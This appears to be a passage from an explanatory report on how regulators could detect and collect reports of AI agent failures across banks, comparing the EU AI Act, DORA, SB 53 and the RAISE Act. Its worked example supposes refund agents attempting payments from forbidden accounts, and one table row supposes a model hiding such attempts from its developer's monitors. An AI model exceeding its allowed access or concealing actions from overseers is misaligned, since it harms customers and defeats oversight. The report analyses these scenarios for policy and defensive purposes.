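|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 26% |
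| 5 | 5 | 10 | 3% |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.3% |
| 40 | 40 | 80 | About 1 in 60 million |

A regulator could therefore act on figures from ten banks. It would still have to rule out other causes, such as a rise in fees in April, which would also make agents reach the limit more often. To do this, it could look at banks whose agents run on other models. If their counts doubled too, the update probably did not cause the increase. No bank can make this comparison alone, and neither can the developer, because it does not see the blocked payments.

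The regulator needs only the number of attempts, the number of refunds the agent handled, and the model version from each bank. But the banks must agree on what counts as an attempt for the total to be meaningful.

### Shared models and hidden suppliers

Anthropic's experiments suggested that firms using the same model are likely to share its faults. The Mills Review applies the same concern to whole markets. According to Freshfields, the review lists correlated behaviour, common points of failure and unexpected interactions between different firms' agents among the risks that may arise even if no individual firm fails.

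Sharing a model changes the pattern of failures more than their average number. Suppose any model has a 2% chance of a faulty update in a given month. If the 40 banks used 40 unrelated models, an average of 0.8 banks would have a fault each month, and a regulator would see problems regularly. If they all use one model, the average is still 0.8, but all 40 banks have a fault in 2% of months and none do in the rest. The chance of four years without a fault is then 38%, so a fault-free record is weak evidence of safety.

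Dependence on one model can also be hard to see. *Frontier and agentic AI*, a 2026 paper that the Dubai Financial Services Authority published with a Cambridge research initiative, warns that a varied set of direct suppliers can hide reliance on the same models, infrastructure and identity services. Suppose the 40 banks buy their agents from eight integrators, each serving five banks. Each integrator then serves only 12.5% of the banks, but if six of them build on the same model, 75% of the banks depend on it. The paper is research, and the authority does not present it as policy.

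The same paper warns that actions that protect one institution can amplify disruption when many take them at once. If all 40 banks switched off their refund agents on the same day, clerks would receive 20,000 complaints a day but, with the staffing in the earlier example, could decide only 6,000. A regulator that finds a shared fault may therefore do better to stop one function, such as payments above the limit, than to tell every bank to shut down its agent.

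These dangers depend on how much important work firms give to shared models. In October 2025 the FSB reported that financial institutions appeared to make only limited use of generative AI for critical functions but were exploring new uses, according to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow, a law firm's blog.

### Four laws on reporting incidents

The 80 attempts would help a regulator only if someone reported them to it. Four laws require companies to report serious failures: Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In the table, "internal use" means a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones.

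| | AI Act, Article 73 | DORA | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Formally applies, with little practical effect before December 2027 | Applies since January 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Who reports | Developer of a high-risk system | Financial firm | Developer of a frontier model | Large developer of frontier models |
| What counts | Serious harm, or a large-scale breach of fundamental rights | Major technology incident | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Largely as in California |
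| Deadline | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and within 24 hours of discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Near misses | No | Voluntary notice of significant cyber threats | Only some cases of deception by a model | Largely as in California |
| Internal use | Not before release | Only if the developer is a financial firm | Yes | Largely as in California |

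#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that decides which systems are high-risk has been delayed. For uses such as credit scoring, that rule applies from 2 December 2027, and it is hard to see how anything could trigger a report before then. The gap arose because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties by delaying only three sections of the Act's third chapter. Those sections include the classification rule, while Article 73 is in a different chapter. In the recitals, the European Union explains the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

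The developer must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or for a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several member states. The developer may send an incomplete report first, but must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. National authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures and must pass every report to the European Commission, so the Commission can see incidents across countries.

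The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists an early warning system for harmful patterns as one purpose of the duty to report serious incidents. But the draft also explains that the Act requires reports only of incidents that lead to serious harm. The duty does not cover events that could have caused harm, which the OECD, whose definitions the draft cites, calls "hazards". The warning therefore comes after someone has been harmed, though it can still come early enough to protect others.

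Breaches of fundamental rights count as serious incidents only if they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. The draft's examples include a credit scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. A firm that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system it uses must tell the developer immediately and then tell the authorities. The draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. This reporting duty is among those postponed to December 2027.

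Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The AI Office will also receive Article 73 reports from developers that build both a model and the system based on it, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But its exclusive authority does not cover systems that financial institutions use under sector rules, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A report about a bank's credit agent could therefore go to one authority and a report about the underlying model to another.

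#### DORA

DORA requires financial firms themselves to report major incidents, meaning those that seriously affect the technology behind their critical or important functions. After the first notice, a firm must send a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one about a month later.

DORA's detailed rules also require a firm to add up recurring incidents. If similar events happen at least twice in six months, have the same apparent cause and together reach the threshold, they count as one major incident. A rule like this could catch the 80 attempts if it applied across firms, but DORA's applies only within one firm. Two blocked attempts at one bank would not reach the threshold because they disrupted no service.

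Firms may also notify their supervisor of significant cyber threats. The Commission's draft describes this as a duty, but DORA itself makes it voluntary.

#### California and New York

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out a great deal, as the July 2026 intrusion showed, because three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. One kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If each wrongly refused refund cost a customer $30, it would take more than 33 million refusals to pass the $1 billion threshold. Arnold and Llerena,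 writing for LawAI, a legal research institute, call this an "exceptionally high bar" for a basic, low-cost reporting duty.

The exception, a model's deception of its developer, is the closest any of the four laws comes to requiring reports of near misses.

SB 53 covers internal use more fully than the other laws do. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, normally every three months. Cal OES accepts these summaries and incident reports, including reports from the public, through a single portal, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

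Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August 2026 to make it stricter. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier, broader bill by Scott Wiener, the legislator who also wrote SB 53. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed that bill.

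California's law inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that both states have enacted rules on incident reporting. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred. A shorter deadline gets required reports to regulators sooner, but it doesn't require developers to report less serious events.

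### One near miss under the four laws

Suppose one of the 40 banks is in Dublin and the model's developer is in California. The refund agent tries to pay from a forbidden account, and the bank's controls block the payment. The bank could tell its supervisor, but none of the four laws would require anyone to report the attempt. The table shows how the facts would have to change for a report to be required, assuming all four laws have taken full effect.

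| What happens | AI Act, Article 73 | DORA | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank blocks the attempt | No report | No report | No report |
| The agent's attempts overload the payment system, and most customers cannot pay for a day | No report, because the refund agent is not high-risk | The bank reports | No report |
| A credit agent on the same model rejects applicants from certain districts for months | The developer reports | No report unless a major technology incident is also involved | No report |
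| The model hides similar attempts from its developer's monitors during ordinary internal work | No report | No report | The developer reports if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

An event is already serious by the time it leads to a report. According to the Commission's draft, limiting the duty to serious incidents filters out the many reports that would need no action from authorities. If 40 banks filed a separate legal notice for each attempt, the regulator would get 80 documents a month about events that did no harm. A monthly count from each bank would give the regulator most of that information in 40 lines.

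### Getting firms to report near misses

Aviation has the best-known system for reporting near misses. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States. NASA does not enforce aviation rules. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does, generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and meets other conditions. People therefore have a reason to report mistakes that nobody else would discover.

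A voluntary reporting scheme for AI agents could collect descriptions of faults, but the number of reports would be a poor measure of risk. Suppose banks normally have 40 incidents a month and report half of them. In April, incidents double to 80, but the banks report only a quarter because their lawyers have become nervous. The regulator receives the usual 20 reports and sees no change. NASA similarly warns that the voluntary reports it collects do not show how often an event happens.

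The regulator can correct for underreporting by checking the raw logs at a few randomly chosen banks. If the logs at five banks contain ten attempts and the banks reported three of them, the reporting rate is about 30%. Ten events give only a rough estimate, but repeated checks would improve it and discourage banks from withholding reports. Banks will soon report less if the regulator counts every report against them.

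Confidentiality encourages candour but can keep information from the people who need it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must each year publish an anonymised, combined account of the incidents it has reviewed. If there were only two or three incidents that year, the account might contain almost no information, and a bank could not tell whether it uses the model concerned.

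The office may also pass a report to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law doesn't mention foreign authorities, so a California report about a fault in the model behind 40 UK refund agents would have no set route to the FCA. A regulator could tell all users of the model which version has the fault and what to check, without naming the firm that reported it. Publishing every detail would be risky, because an account of how an agent got past a control could help someone else do the same.

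### Ways to look across firms

Incident reports describe events one at a time. Authorities have created or proposed several other tools for seeing a whole market.

| Tool | Status | What it has achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Register of technology suppliers | In use under DORA | EU authorities used it to identify 19 critical suppliers |
| Register of agents | The Mills Review proposes related standards | No track record |
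| UK critical third parties regime | In force since January 2025 | Depends on which suppliers the Treasury designates |
| FSB indicators of AI adoption | Published in October 2025, for voluntary use | A common starting point for measuring dependence |
| Stress tests specific to AI | A parliamentary committee recommended them in January 2026 | No track record |
| Supervision with AI agents | The Mills Review recommended it in July 2026 | No track record |

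#### Registers

DORA requires each financial firm to keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. For critical functions, the register also covers important subcontractors, so it can reveal dependence on companies that a list of direct suppliers would omit. In November 2025, EU authorities used these registers to designate 19 suppliers for direct oversight. The 19 include large cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models. The designations are good evidence that registers can identify suppliers that many firms depend on, but they don't show that the oversight prevents failures.

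A register of agents would go further by recording what each one does, which model version it runs on and what it may access. The regulator could then find all 40 refund agents within minutes of learning about a faulty update. The Mills Review recommends a framework for how firms authorise agents, identify them and hold someone accountable. Freshfields says this could be a "trusted agent protocol" that firms follow, or a set of standards within open finance, the sharing of customers' financial data with their consent. Either could supply the identifiers a register needs.

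A register of agents is hard to keep current. Some agents create others for a task that lasts minutes, and registering each one would be pointless. A workable register might list only systems that can move money or decide a customer's claim, and firms might have to update it whenever a system's model or permissions change. The AI Act provides for an EU database of high-risk systems, but it lists products and would not show every bank that uses an agent.

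#### Critical third parties

If a supplier designated under the UK's critical third parties regime breaks the regulators' rules, the regulators can bar it from serving UK firms, bar firms from using it, or set conditions. In July 2026 Freshfields advised firms to prepare in case the Treasury designated major providers by the end of the year.

Banning a model that 40 banks use would cause the disruption that the regime is meant to prevent, so the power to impose conditions is more useful. For example, regulators could require a developer to give banks two weeks' notice of an update. The Mills Review recommends that the FCA consider asking the government to extend its powers beyond risks to the financial system as a whole. Without that change, an incident that blocked 80 payments would be too small for the powers to cover.

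#### Indicators and stress tests

In its October 2025 report, the FSB suggests indicators that national authorities can use to track AI adoption and dependence on a few suppliers. It encourages authorities to work with industry to turn these indicators into formal metrics, share data with other domestic authorities, and move toward common international definitions. Few can do this yet, because most collect no data on AI adoption.

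These indicators show where a fault could spread, but they do not detect the fault. A regulator that knows 75% of banks depend on one model has a good reason to collect near misses from those banks first, but it would learn nothing about the 80 attempts from that figure.

A stress test assesses how firms would cope with a specified shock. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank of England and the FCA run such tests for AI. In the obvious scenario, the shared model stops working for three days at the end of a month, and each bank shows how many complaints it can still decide. This tests only recovery, because an outage is easy to notice.

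A better test of early detection would leave the model running but introduce errors into its decisions. The regulator could give each bank simulated results in which the agent refuses 2% more valid claims than before, and record how many days pass before someone raises an alarm. If 35 of 40 banks never notice, the regulator knows that it can't rely on the banks to report this kind of fault. The exercise must use test copies, because refusing real customers' valid claims would harm them.

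#### Supervision with AI agents

The Mills Review recommends that the FCA build AI tools for its own work and move from occasional document reviews toward more continuous supervision. According to Freshfields, agents could sort firms' submissions, test evidence against the FCA's expectations, draft requests for information and keep logs of open issues. At first, the agents would only recommend or prepare actions, and people would still decide.

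Recognising that 80 attempts belong together is harder than adding them up, which doesn't require AI. One bank may describe an attempt as a "routing error", another as an "access violation" and a third as an "unusual payment request". A language model could group these descriptions much faster than a supervisor reading 40 reports. It could then draft a question to all 40 banks for a supervisor to approve.

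The FCA would face the same problem with false alarms as the banks. If its software tracks 20 indicators at each of 40 banks, it checks 800 figures a month. A 1% false-alarm rate would then produce eight false alerts a month, which a small team can handle, but at 1,000 firms it would produce 200. The FCA's agents might also miss the same problems as the banks' agents if both run on the same model, so the FCA should test its tools on past cases where it already knows what went wrong.

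### Powers to demand information

A regulator that suspects a problem can sometimes compel a company to hand over documents or testify. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

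The FTC used its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, so it did not have to wait for a law on AI incidents. With a subpoena, it can also obtain records of near misses that companies have no duty to report. But the agency gets only what it knows to ask for, and it usually issues a subpoena after a public sign of trouble. The FTC began its inquiry in the summer of 2026, and the public learned of the subpoenas only in the autumn. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

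Under the Digital Omnibus, the EU's AI Office can investigate systems under its exclusive authority by entering a company's premises, copying records, questioning staff, ordering access to an AI system and requiring the company to preserve data. It can enforce several of these powers with daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. It can use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, which could make it harder for a financial supervisor to act on the same evidence.

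In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed a more permanent arrangement, in which legislation would place evaluators inside the leading AI laboratories, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Bank supervision is a partial precedent, since examiners work continuously at some of the largest US banks. An evaluator with access to a laboratory's internal alerts could ask about a weak signal on the day it appears, before it meets any legal definition of an incident.

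*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Amodei runs one of the companies the law would bind, and such companies can gain from rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet. That is a reason to examine who would bear the costs, but it does not show that inside evaluators would fail. Their independence would depend on who pays them, how long they stay at one company, and whether they can report without its permission. The evaluators would also see little of how banks use the model, so a regulator would still need the banks' figures.

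### Expertise and overlapping rules

Regulators need people who can interpret the results of all these tools. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The later careers of the report's contributors illustrate how small the pool of experts is. One writer has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The AI Office can appoint independent experts and auditors to help with difficult cases, but this is less useful for daily monitoring, because someone has to notice that a case is difficult.

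Reporting rules also differ by jurisdiction, which splits the evidence among authorities. A bank in Dublin may have to notify its supervisor within hours, while the developer has 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. To reduce duplicate reporting, California may let developers comply with an equivalent federal rule instead of its own. Where a financial firm already has an equivalent duty, such as DORA's, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. These provisions spare companies some paperwork, but they also mean no single authority receives every report.

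A regulator that combines reports has to avoid counting the same problem more than once. One faulty update could lead to a report from the developer and 40 more from banks, on different days and under different names. Unless each report includes the model and its version, the regulator cannot tell whether all 41 describe the same problem.
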